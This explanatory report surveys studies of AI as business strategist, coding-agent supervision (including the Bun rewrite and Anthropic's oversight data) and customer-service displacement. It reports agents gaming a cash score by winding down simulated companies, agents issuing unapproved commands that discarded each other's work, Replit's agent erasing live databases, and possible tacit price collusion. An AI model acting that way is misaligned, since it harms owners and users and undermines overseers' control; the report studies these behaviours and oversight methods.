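Dai and colleagues also report that models that engage more deeply with conflicting advice act less decisively, but their scores don't really support this. Gemma and GPT-OSS, the two models best at reconciling the advice, also scored highest for being suitably bold.

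All these results are weak evidence of what AI can do now. The models were small or old even at the time, though Dai and colleagues call them frontier models. Each model tried each scenario once, no people took the test, and a single model played the four advisers as well as the CEO.

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave stronger models a harder task. Each model ran a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It set prices, bought advertising, funded research, negotiated with large clients and paid for market research. It could also write programs to analyse the company's records. The simulation hid what customers wanted, and competitors kept improving their products. The score was the cash left at the end.

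Each model had three attempts. In their best attempts, Claude Fable 5 finished with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. The other 13 models ended below the starting balance or went bankrupt. But Sol also went bankrupt around day 190 in both of its other attempts.

No model beat a simple rule that kept prices fixed, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted capacity to recent use. The rule finished with $15.8 million. The comparison slightly favors the rule, because the researchers found it by trying many versions in the simulation and keeping the best, and a real company cannot rerun 500 days of business to test different prices.

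The scoring also made winding down the company a sensible way to finish with plenty of cash. Opus 4.8 had no customers left by the middle of its best run, and Sol had none by day 420. The owners of a real company that did this would have no business left to run after day 500.

Other tests of this kind had similar results in early 2026. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), 11 models managed a simulated company's finances, and the company survived to the end in only 16% of their attempts. Five of the models failed every time. Two human experts who used the same tools did far better.

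### Newer models and their rivals

The most recent of these simulations produced results more favorable to AI. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, September 2026) placed eight companies in one market for 500 simulated days. Each company started with $500,000 and had an AI agent as its CEO. Once a week, the agents revised their prices, stock, advertising and research without seeing one another's accounts.

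Yan and colleagues measured what a CEO agent contributed by running each market again with a fixed rule in place of one agent. The rule came from a separate search, as in Chen and colleagues' test. Comparing the two runs showed how the company did with the agent rather than the rule, and how the change affected its seven rivals.

| CEO | Average gain or loss | Effect on the seven rivals combined, compared with the rule |
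|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +$117,000 | +$350,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +$98,000 | −$221,000 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +$8,000 | +$134,000 |
| Fixed rule | −$47,000 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −$115,000 | −$98,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$120,000 | +$109,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −$159,000 | −$518,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −$314,000 | −$131,000 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −$435,000 | −$180,000 |

Three of the eight models made money on average and beat the rule, which no model had managed in Chen and colleagues' simulation. The two simulations differ, so the results don't prove that models improved in three months. But neither Astra nor Sol went bankrupt in any of its 24 runs, whereas Sol had gone bankrupt in two of its three attempts at the earlier test. This test did not include Claude Fable 5, which led the earlier one.

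Astra and Sol made similar amounts of money in different ways. Astra kept trimming stock and unused capacity. Sol spent more on advertising and capacity, took more orders, and cut back when demand weakened. Sol's rivals lost more in sales than they saved by spending less, whereas Astra's rivals saved more than they lost. Yan and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but have not tested it.

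More worryingly, AI strategists might stop competing. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Csaszar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the special issue's introductory essay, summarises a theoretical model of this by Nataliia Neshenko and Michael Ryall. The model's AI systems learn from feedback and look only a limited distance ahead. They may learn and innovate quickly at first, but their strategies can then settle into a stable pattern in which innovation stops.

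The pattern amounts to tacit collusion, in which firms compete less aggressively without agreeing to. Suppose two kitchenware chains each use AI to set prices, and each chain's system matches the other's discounts. Both systems may learn to keep prices high. People could break the pattern with a new idea, such as a different kind of product, but Zenger says in the announcement that they may rationally prefer the comfort of a profitable status quo. On this account, firms would still need human strategists to develop new ideas but would have little reason to let them try.

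The results from CEO Arena do not suggest that the agents colluded to keep prices high. In the three markets where AI ran every company, the eight companies lost money overall. The Doubao agent followed a rival's prices and sometimes discounted further. However, Yan and colleagues did not set out to test for collusion, and agents that compete for years rather than 500 days would have more time to learn that price cuts are unprofitable.

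### Framing the problem and inventing options

In all these tests, somebody else had already defined the problem. The battery manufacturer chooses between two batteries, and no player can sell the factory and move into solar panels.

*Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) provides some evidence that AI models can already generate and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. It used data from a start-up accelerator and a start-up competition. Experienced investors rated the models' business plans slightly higher on average than the entrepreneurs' plans. However, the investors rated only written plans, and a plan that reads well can still fail. Investors and models may also share prejudices about what a good plan looks like.

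Strategists often find new options by analogy, as when a tool-hire shop gives the kitchenware chain the idea of renting out tents. Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam compared people with eight AI models at this task, but published accounts of their results disagree. According to the introductory essay by Csaszar and colleagues, people overlooked many valid analogies but rarely misapplied one, while the models missed few but also offered many that did not fit the problem. Zenger, the journal's editor, gives the same account in his announcement. The paper on the Kickstarter tournament, which shares an author with the essay, instead cites the study as showing that models are better than people at matching analogies to problems. The essay's account is probably right, because it is more detailed and the editor agrees with it. If so, a model would be useful for listing possible analogies, but a person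 would still have to reject most of them.

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that AI cannot do the most important part of strategy because it makes predictions from data about the past. A strategist who wants to do something new needs a theory of cause and effect that explains why it would work, and the existing data may not support that theory or may even count against it. Felin and Holweg call this a data–belief asymmetry and argue that people, unlike AI, can reason from such a theory. Their main example is heavier-than-air flight. Around 1900, the record of failed attempts gave little reason to believe in flying machines, but the Wright brothers had a theory of what a working one would need, and they built a wind tunnel to produce the data that did not exist yet.

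Felin develops the argument in Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues (2026), a debate in the special issue, also titled *Can AI Do Strategy?*. Felin imagines a language model trained in 1633, the year of Galileo's trial, on every scientific text up to then. Felin thinks it would reproduce the view, held in most of those texts, that Galileo's theory was delusional, and would have "no way whatsoever" of going beyond them. Strategy poses a further difficulty because a firm profits from a belief that others don't share, while a model reproduces the view of the population it learned from.

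Csaszar replies in the same debate that people also learn only from past experience. An AI system does not have to think as a strategist does, just as a dishwasher does not wash plates by hand. It could generate and assess millions of combinations of products and markets, including some no team would have time to consider. Several agents could also debate a plan, with one proposing it, another criticizing it and a third playing the competitors.

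Felin's example of 1633 does not prove enough to support the argument. The model's training data would have included Galileo's own books, along with those of Copernicus and Kepler. A model that reports the majority view when asked about a theory might still develop the minority view when asked to. Researchers at the University of Zurich have trained models only on texts from before a certain date, such as 1913, so this can be tested directly. Because those models are small, their failures would not show that a large model would fail too.

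AI models can also produce new data. The agents in Chen and colleagues' simulation could pay for market research to find customer groups they did not know about, and Claude Fable 5 kept changing its plan late into the run as conditions shifted. This is much less than inventing the aeroplane, but it does involve acting on the world to learn something that existing records do not contain.

Allen and McDonald found that the newest models favoured old products, defending the business with a track record and giving too few resources to the one without. Earlier models, which also learned from past text, balanced the two better than the average MBA student. The favouritism therefore seems more likely to come from how developers train particular models, which they can change, than from the technology itself. This makes it weaker evidence for Felin and Holweg than it first appears.

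The paper on the Kickstarter tournament acknowledges that its results do not refute the objection either. The products were new, but consumers' tastes were probably much the same as before, and the models only judged ideas that people had already come up with. None of these studies tested whether a company prospered after an AI system was free to redefine its problem. Felin and Holweg may therefore be right about present models, but their stronger claim, that no such system could ever do this, rests on the thought experiments.

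Another objection is that AI cannot give a firm a lasting advantage, because its competitors can buy the same AI. Csaszar responds by comparing AI with the internet in 1995, which many firms could use but which Amazon and Google used best. This is a fair answer about advantage, but it leaves a large role for the people who saw what the internet was good for. Mari Sako, a management scholar at Oxford, also argues that even if AI made all the strategic decisions, people would still frame the problems and judge which tasks to give it.

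### Which decisions companies hand over

Csaszar and colleagues distinguish how well AI performs from how much companies let it decide, and describe each with its own ladder. The causal ladder, which extends a scheme by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, ranks strategic tasks by the reasoning they require.

| Level | Question | At the kitchenware chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prediction | What will happen if things continue? | How many saucepans will we sell next spring? |
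| 2. Intervention | What happens if we do X? | Will a discount on saucepans raise profits? |
| 3. Extrapolation | What would happen if we did something we have never tried? | Could we rent out tents, as tool-hire shops rent out drills? |
| 4. New model | What would make a new state of affairs possible? | What business could we build for people who never cook? |

The first level, prediction, is easily confused with the second, causation. If customers of the delivery company DoorDash who receive coupons order more often, the company can use that pattern to predict their orders. But the coupons may not cause the extra orders. Many of these customers might have ordered anyway, in which case sending more coupons would waste money. The Kickstarter tournament belongs on the first level, and the simulations mostly test the second and third. Felin and Holweg's objection concerns the fourth, for which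 Csaszar and colleagues give the example of Sam Walton creating Walmart.

The tiers of the delegation ladder correspond to stages in a strategist's career. On the lowest tier, AI gathers and summarises information, as an analyst does. On the second, it recommends options, as an associate does. On the third, it makes recurring decisions within fixed limits, as a unit manager does when adjusting prices in response to competitors. On the fourth, it commits the company to acquisitions or new markets, as a CEO does.

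A task from any level of the causal ladder can in principle sit on any tier of the delegation ladder. According to Csaszar and colleagues, a task moves up the delegation ladder if the company can score the decisions credibly and often, contain or reverse mistakes, define exactly what counts as a good result, and hold someone responsible. The reasoning behind a decision matters less. In stock trading, for instance, competition quickly pushed decisions towards algorithms once they had a verified record of doing better. Csaszar and colleagues conclude that AI will enter strategy first where its performance is easiest to measure, rather than where the required reasoning is deepest.

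The test results are compatible with this claim, since the models' clearest advantage over people was in forecasting, where the outcomes were known within weeks. But the tests measured ability, while the claim is about what companies do. The businesses that Anthropic and Andon Labs set up provide a little evidence about that, and it fits the claim well. Anthropic let its lunchroom agent set prices, a frequent decision with quick feedback, but required human approval for payments.

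Andon Market fits Csaszar and colleagues' slogan about measurability less well. Andon let Luna decide what kind of shop to open, and that decision is hard to score even after five months of losses. Andon could tolerate this because it had capped Luna's budget and wanted to see what would go wrong. Limiting the possible damage can therefore make up for poor measurement, at least when the owner is running an experiment. Csaszar and colleagues list such limits among their conditions, so their full argument fits this case better than the slogan does.

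If a company can score a decision cheaply and often, it may not need an AI model to make that decision. The fixed rule in Chen and colleagues' simulation used no language model, yet it beat every model. A rule is also cheaper to run than an agent and easier to check. In those cases, ordinary software would take over the strategist's decisions, as it presumably already has for many pricing and stock decisions.

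Somebody has to choose how an AI strategist is scored. Sol and Opus 4.8 pursued the goal set in their test and finished with plenty of cash and no customers. A board that rewarded an AI strategist for year-end cash might lose real customers in the same way. Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge the danger and cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A strategist who hands over the decisions but writes and revises the score still sets the goal, though one such person might be enough for decisions that used to occupy a whole department.

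In February 2026, the paper on the Kickstarter tournament described the highest tier, the AI CEO, as still "unrealized". It quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who expects an AI CEO to one day run the company much better than he does. Some agents have already held the title, including Seymour Cash in Anthropic's lunchroom. Luna had more real authority than Cash, but only within limits set by Andon's founders, who could take the shop back at any time.

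## Coding agents and the developers who supervise them

Software meets most of the conditions that Csaszar and colleagues set for handing decisions to AI. A company can test a new version of a program within minutes and usually go back to the old version if something breaks. Developers have therefore handed over more decisions than most people. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the almost one million agent actions sampled for Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

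Much of a developer's job used to be implementation, which meant writing the code once somebody had decided what a program should do. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex now do a lot of that writing. The developer describes a change in ordinary language and supervises the agent, which reads the existing program, edits its files and runs commands until it finishes or needs an answer. This displaces developers if the firm then employs fewer of them; otherwise, it only changes their role.

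### One task from specification to release

Suppose the kitchenware chain has decided to hire out tents, and a developer has to add this to its website.

The developer starts with a specification. It requires that customers be able to choose dates and pay a deposit, and that nobody be able to book a tent that is already out. It also sets limits on the agent, for example by barring changes to the existing payment system. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) quotes a developer who writes a "change contract" listing the files the agent may edit, the behaviour expected and the things it must not touch. People make nearly all the decisions at this step.

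The agent then reads the website's code and proposes a plan, which might include a new database table for bookings, and the developer asks for changes until the plan looks right. The developer makes the final decision, but the agent has often chosen the options. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code stops on its own, the most common reason (35% of cases) is to offer the user a choice between approaches.

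The agent then works alone, deciding which files to edit, what code to write and which commands to run. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can switch on automatic approval, after which it makes these decisions autonomously. Some developers watch the agent work, while others plan a second task for another agent. One developer whom Park and colleagues observed sometimes watches YouTube instead.

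The agent can also write and run the tests, short programs that check whether the new feature works. An agent that writes its own tests has much influence over what counts as finished. Its tests might confirm that a customer can book a tent but not check whether two customers can book the same one. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), one developer argues that people should take full responsibility for the tests, and that if they could guarantee good ones, nobody would need to look at the agent's code.

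Most developers still look at the agent's work. They read the diff, which shows every line the agent added or removed, and try out the booking page. If something is wrong, they explain the problem to the agent or fix it by hand, which is often quicker for a small change.

Last, somebody puts the new version on the live website. Developers are wary of letting agents do this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. Even so, agents increasingly help with releases. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that, across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, the share devoted to operating software, which includes putting it live, grew from 14% to 21%.

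For the same study, an AI model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. A typical session contained about four prompts from the user, and each prompt led to around ten actions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. These percentages fit a division of work in which the developer plans and the agent implements, although Claude still made about 30% of the planning decisions. They also give a choice of database the same weight as a choice of file name, so they can't show who made the most important decisions.

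### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's earlier study, from February 2026, measured how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions, so their greater use of automatic approval does not necessarily mean they had stopped paying attention. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

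Both figures can rise because approval and interruption are alternative ways to catch a mistake. Suppose the agent is about to edit the payment system, which the specification prohibits. A new user sees a request for permission and refuses, so there is nothing to interrupt. An experienced user who has switched on automatic approval sees the edit happening and stops the agent. As people move from approval to monitoring, they approve fewer actions by hand and interrupt more often. Even so, at four turns a session, interrupting 9% of turns means only about one interruption every three sessions, compared with one every five for beginners.

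Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but others also fit the figures. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so a beginner who has never opened the settings looks cautious. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more correction whatever the approval setting. They are also unusually heavy users. The data on experience cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published its study had averaged about five a day, including weekends. Some of them may have preferred automatic approval from the start. The two figures are also separate averages, so the people who approve everything automatically may not be the people who interrupt.

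Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. This is consistent with the rise from 5% to 9%, because that comparison is between less and more experienced users, while this one follows a single company over time as the tools improved. Better models probably need less correction, and experienced users probably notice sooner when it is needed.

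The longest stretches of unsupervised work also grew. In October 2025, the longest one in a thousand turns lasted more than about 25 minutes, and by January 2026 they lasted more than 45 minutes. The typical turn still lasted only about 45 seconds.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should focus on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene, rather than require people to approve every action. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells the agent, and an agent that asks for approval less often is easier to sell. The argument also depends on people watching the agent. Anthropic's logs record when a user interrupted the agent, but they can't show whether a user who didn't interrupt was watching.

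### How developers check the work

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for a study published in June 2026. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers described four forms of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it worked, and reviewing the result. They rarely monitored the agent because they had broken their work into small tasks that it finished quickly, so they could glance at its progress or skip straight to the review. This doesn't fit well with the idea that monitoring replaces approval, though developers who now leave agents running for longer may watch them more.

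Developers often did not review the agents' code thoroughly. Some said they read every line, at least when the code would become part of a larger system. But agents produced a lot of code, and developers found it harder to read than their own, so they took shortcuts. They checked the agent's plan and assumed the code followed it, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed summaries and file lists for anything odd. When they knew too little to judge the code, they trusted the agent. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

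Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, since reading everything would use up most of the time the agent saved. But the shortcuts fail in predictable ways. Checking the plan doesn't help if the agent departs from it, and passing tests don't cover cases nobody thought to test.

In a September 2026 study, Park and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers use their usual agents on their own tasks for about 40 minutes, then asked each to draw a diagram of how they supervised. They compared these diagrams with Thomas Sheridan's older framework for people who supervise autopilots and industrial robots. In that framework, the supervisor plans, teaches the machine by turning the plan into commands, monitors it, intervenes and learns from the result.

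Coding agents change this sequence. The plan is also the command, because the agent can act on ordinary language. Review becomes a separate stage because the agent fills gaps in the plan with guesses that the supervisor can see only in the finished work. The supervisor records lessons in files that the agent reads next time, rather than only remembering them. Park and colleagues also had to add a Wait stage for periods when the agent works and the developer does something else.

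They then used the framework to analyse 102 Reddit discussions among developers from May to August 2026. Many developers were trying to supervise less. Some put more effort into the plan so that they could leave the agent alone for longer. Others automated their own corrections. One was tired of repeating the same review comments and built a program that checks for the problem before the code goes any further. Supervisors who do this are automating part of their own job as well as the implementer's. Park and colleagues acknowledge that neither the observations nor the Reddit threads show which of these methods produce better software.

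### Careful with code, careless with commands

A coding agent can do harm that never shows up in the code, such as deleting a database or reading a file of passwords while producing a good booking page. In their November 2026 study, Wu and colleagues therefore asked developers separately about reviewing code and approving actions. They recruited current users of coding agents in August and September 2026, mostly through LinkedIn and the survey platform Prolific, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after screening out bots, duplicates and careless answers.

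About half of the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Of these, 61% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other respondents, a difference that was not statistically significant. The share of respondents who often approved an action without close review was lowest for letting an agent read passwords and other secrets (21%) and highest for letting it connect to the internet or to outside tools (36%).

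The 61% is less alarming than it sounds, because a developer counts towards it by approving just one kind of action without checking it, which can be sensible if the action is familiar and harmless. The survey, with only about a hundred people in each group, is also too small to rule out that careful reviewers are moderately more careful about actions too. Most actions do little lasting harm. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of those in its sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But if that rate held in a typical Claude Code session of about forty actions, an irreversible one would occur roughly every third session.

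Developers who knew about the dangers tended to review agents' actions less closely. Among respondents who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowledgeable users may watch the agent instead, as Anthropic's account would predict, and 57% of respondents said they watched its output and stepped in when needed. But developers who gave their agents more autonomy did not use more safeguards, and only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

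Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in how much autonomy agents had, while differences between kinds of work, such as testing and planning, explained only 2%. Even if an employer thinks the firm has a policy on agents, each developer may therefore be deciding how much autonomy to give them.

Half of the respondents said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long. In those cases, the agent makes the decision in practice, even though the developer formally has the right to make it.

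Although agents had reduced the workload of 83% of respondents, 63% found at least five of ten supervisory activities very or extremely demanding. Understanding code they had not written was the most demanding, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the agents. Managers who see agents writing the code may underestimate how much work is left.

### The Bun rewrite

People cannot realistically review every line when agents rewrite an entire program. Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, because Rust automatically rejects many of the memory errors that kept crashing Bun. Sumner estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that this would have taken a small team of engineers a full year. Agents running on Claude rewrote all 535,496 lines in 11 days in May 2026.

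The AI usage for the rewrite would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, according to Willison (2026). Sumner did not have to pay this because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and Sumner works for the company. That connection is also a reason to read the account with some care, but the new version has been tested in serious use. Claude Code has run on it since 17 June, and apart from a slightly faster start, hardly anyone noticed the change.

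Sumner's work was almost entirely strategy and supervision. Sumner decided to attempt the rewrite and to do it all at once. Sumner then spent about three hours discussing it with Claude, which produced a guide to translating Zig into Rust, and read the guide over. A trial on three of the 1,448 files followed. During the main run, 64 agents worked at once and wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute. The translation took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, but none of the new code worked at first, and the agents spent much of the remaining time repairing it. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading their output for problems, and usually responded to them by changing the instructions that had caused them instead of correcting the code by hand.

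The agents also damaged one another's work, because they were sharing a single copy of the code. About two minutes into the first full run, one agent issued a command that sets aside unfinished changes. Another issued the command that restores them, and a command that discards unfinished changes followed. No person had approved any of these commands. Sumner had the workflow changed to forbid them, along with anything else that could affect more than the file an agent was working on. Requiring approval for each command would not have worked, because no single person could have kept up with the requests.

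This did little harm, because the run had barely begun and no customer depended on that copy. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention a far more serious example, in which Replit's coding agent erased live databases. Sumner responded by restricting what the agents may do, which is close to what other developers want. When Wu and colleagues asked respondents what would persuade them to grant more autonomy, two thirds of the answers called for more reliable agents, and 59% called for firmer limits, more visible actions or mistakes that are easier to undo. A written instruction is a fairly weak limit, however, since it works only if the agent obeys it.

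If Sumner's estimate is anywhere near right, the rewrite saved a great deal of labour. But translation is an unusually favourable task for coding agents. The old version of Bun specified exactly what the new one should do, and its tests, which make about a million individual checks, worked equally well for both. A new page like the tent-hire one has no earlier version to compare it with.

The Bun rewrite probably also displaced no one. Sumner writes that a year without visible improvements was not a realistic option, so without agents the team would have kept Zig and gone on fixing bugs instead of paying people to do the rewrite. Displacement is more likely in new software. OpenAI reports that three engineers directing Codex produced about a million lines in five months, starting from no human-written code. A company would once have had to hire more engineers to build a product of that size.

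### Agents that review agents

Sumner could accept a million lines that no person had read because other agents had read them. Each agent that wrote code had at least two reviewers, also Claude. Each reviewer saw only the diff, not the writer's reasoning, and was told to assume the code was wrong. In one example Sumner gives, a reviewer caught code that looked plausible and passed Rust's automatic checks but would have released the same memory twice, which could have crashed the program.

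Bun's AI reviewers worked much better than the AI boss in Anthropic's lunchroom, which shared a model with the agent it managed and favored the same bad ideas. Bun's reviewers also shared a model with the agents that wrote the code, but they had a narrow task and didn't hold all-night conversations with those agents, and the tests would expose many of the errors they missed.

Other developers try to make the review more varied. Some developers quoted by Park and colleagues use models from different companies, on the theory that each misses different problems. Another runs separate reviews for security, missing tests and needless complexity, because a reviewer that looks for everything tends to give generic advice. Several still read the code themselves at the end, once the agents have removed the obvious mistakes.

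AI systems have begun to approve actions as well. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, uses an AI classifier to judge actions that fixed rules don't cover. The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and explains why to the agent, which can often find a safer way to proceed. Only about 7% of conversations in this mode interrupt the user. The classifier therefore spares users many approval requests, but these figures don't measure how many dangerous actions it lets through. Even a mediocre classifier may do better than a developer who approves such requests without reading them.

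Fixed tests that agents can't edit don't depend on any agent's judgement, so agents can take over much of the supervision where such tests exist. This is one reason the Bun rewrite needed only one engineer. A person still has to choose the tests and prevent the agents from changing them. Where quality is a matter of judgement, reviewers have no such tests to rely on, and a second agent's agreement is weaker evidence if both agents run on the same model.

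### Who gets to supervise

Even if every coding agent needs a human supervisor, that person doesn't have to be a developer. In a June 2026 study, Anthropic inferred users' occupations from their sessions and counted a session as a verified success if it met the user's goal and there was hard evidence of this, such as passing tests. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations had a verified success rate of 34%, compared with 29% for everyone else. Managers had a slightly higher rate than the software professionals.

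Knowledge of the subject made a larger difference. Across all sessions, users who appeared to be novices at the task had a verified success rate of 15%, compared with 28–33% for those at an intermediate level or above. An accountant who has never programmed in Python but knows exactly how the books should balance counts as an expert here. At the kitchenware chain, the person who handles returns might specify the tent-hire page better than a developer would, because they have seen how many tents come back late and wet.

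The comparison probably makes the amateurs look better than they are. An accountant's script is usually simpler than a program with half a million lines, and Anthropic could not see whether anybody went on to use the code. But plenty of business software is closer to the accountant's script. A firm might stop hiring developers for such work and have other departments do it, without giving anyone the title of agent supervisor.

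Professional developers worry instead that they will gradually lose the understanding that makes them good supervisors. Of the 21 engineers in *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026), nearly all with at least eight years' experience, 13 named subtle bugs that pass review as a main concern about coding agents, and 12 named the erosion of their own understanding of the code. Some developers deliberately keep in practice. Half of Wu and colleagues' respondents work without an agent when they want to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill, and one developer quoted by Park and colleagues periodically rewrites a risky piece of code by hand, "just to keep the map in my head".

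Beginners have usually acquired that understanding by doing the small, routine tasks that are now easiest to give to an agent. There is some evidence, though it is mixed, that firms are hiring fewer young people to do these tasks.

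## Customer service and entry-level jobs

Displacement should be easier to detect in customer service than in software. A developer who no longer writes code still decides what to build, but most customer service representatives carry out a policy somebody else wrote, so they have less other work left if AI takes over that task. There are also many of them, about three million in the US and 17 million worldwide according to ABC Money's *The Death of the Call Center* (2026), though the second figure is a rough industry estimate.

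### How an AI agent handles a refund

Suppose a customer writes to the kitchenware chain to say that a new tent leaks. An AI agent with access to the chain's records would typically take these steps:

1. It identifies the customer, for example by matching the order number to an email address and sending a code to the customer's phone.
2. It applies the returns policy, which means checking when the customer bought the tent and whether the policy covers leaks.
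3. It acts by paying the refund and sending a return label.
4. If the policy doesn't settle the matter, or the refund is above a set limit, it escalates the case to a person.

The agent decides on its own whether to pay the refund, but the decision is narrow because the chain has already set the returns period and the limit. The chain would do well to build the limit into its payment system, because even more people have a reason to fool an agent at a refund desk than at Anthropic's lunchroom shop.

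Simple requests are the first to go to AI. In TechTarget's *World leaders confront AI layoffs; more in store for contact centers*, Kate Leggett of the research firm Forrester gives examples such as asking where an order is or whether a dress comes in another colour. Requests that still need a person often involve company records that are incomplete or wrong. ETV Bharat's *'Press 1 For A Human'* (2026) describes a delivery app that still gives an arrival time of 25 minutes, although the courier has gone off-route, stopped moving and stopped answering the phone. Identity theft is hard for a similar reason, because the thief may have changed the details the agent uses to identify the customer.

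Cresta, a company that sells AI for customer service, reports that AI resolves only 9% of support conversations by itself, while 76% involve both AI and a person. That 76% could include conversations where AI drafts every reply and others where it only summarises the call afterwards. The consultancy Gartner expects AI to resolve 80% of common queries on its own by 2029, but this forecast doesn't cover unusual or difficult queries.

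The share of requests that AI takes over also overstates the number of jobs at stake. Suppose an AI agent takes 60 of every 100 calls to the kitchenware chain, all simple ones that used to last three minutes each, and leaves 40 that last ten minutes each. The representatives used to spend 580 minutes on the 100 calls and now spend 400, so their workload falls by 31%, while the number of calls they take falls by 60%.

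Companies are keeping their chatbots, though surveys disagree about whether customers mind. A Salesforce executive claims that 94% of consumers choose AI when given the option, whereas a report by HubSpot and SurveyMonkey found that 82% prefer human support. Both could be true, because someone who prefers a human may still choose AI to avoid waiting twenty minutes in a queue.

### Klarna and Salesforce

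Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time representatives. The 700 figure was an estimate of the labour saved, not a count of people who lost their jobs, but ABC Money, like many others, claims that Klarna replaced 700 of its 3,000 representatives. Many of the representatives worked for outside contractors, which could move them to other clients, so the effect on employment is hard to see from Klarna's own payroll.

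In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had focused too much on cost, that quality had suffered, and that it was recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. ABC Money reports that identity theft cases were too messy for the AI, and that Klarna hired seven freelancers in 2026 to handle complicated complaints. It gives no source for that number, but if it is right, the rehiring was tiny. Klarna also kept raising its estimate of the AI assistant's work, which reached the equivalent of 853 full-time representatives by November 2025. Klarna therefore restored some human service while AI did more of the work than before, contrary to the popular story that it gave up on AI.

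Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, said on a podcast in 2025 that it had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because it needed fewer people. Salesforce said its AI product, Agentforce, had reduced the number of cases reaching staff, so it no longer needed to fill vacancies for support engineers, and that it had moved hundreds of employees into other areas, such as sales. Those transfers explain only part of the reduction, and the rest was presumably a mix of unfilled vacancies and dismissals. Even so, the number of support staff fell by more than 40%, which is displacement if Agentforce was the cause.

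Both companies had reasons to give AI the credit. Salesforce wants other firms to buy Agentforce, and Klarna was preparing to sell its shares to the public. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) also warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that companies sometimes use AI as a cover for redundancies that have other causes.

### Call centres worldwide

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) found that call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment had fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, most steeply in the latest one. Before that, it had not fallen year on year since 2009.

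To judge whether AI is responsible, Revelio compared call centres in middle-income countries with other office work in the same countries. The two grew together until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Since then, call centres have stalled or shrunk while other office work has kept growing. A general economic slowdown would have hurt both, so it is a less likely explanation. The comparison doesn't rule out causes specific to call centres, such as better self-service websites or a return to normal after the pandemic. AI may also be slowing the growth of other office work, in which case the comparison understates its effect.

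The Philippines, one of the industry's main centres, is still adding staff. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist JC Punongbayan cites trade association figures showing that Philippine contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million. This growth is compatible with a global decline. The decline began in high-income countries, and a company that cuts its American call centre may send some of the remaining calls to Manila. The Philippine figures also include back-office work that Revelio would not count as call centre employment.

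AI may even help the offshore centres grow. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when language is less of an obstacle. As a precedent, Fortune cites research finding that an early AI feature for translating eBay listings raised exports by 17.5%.

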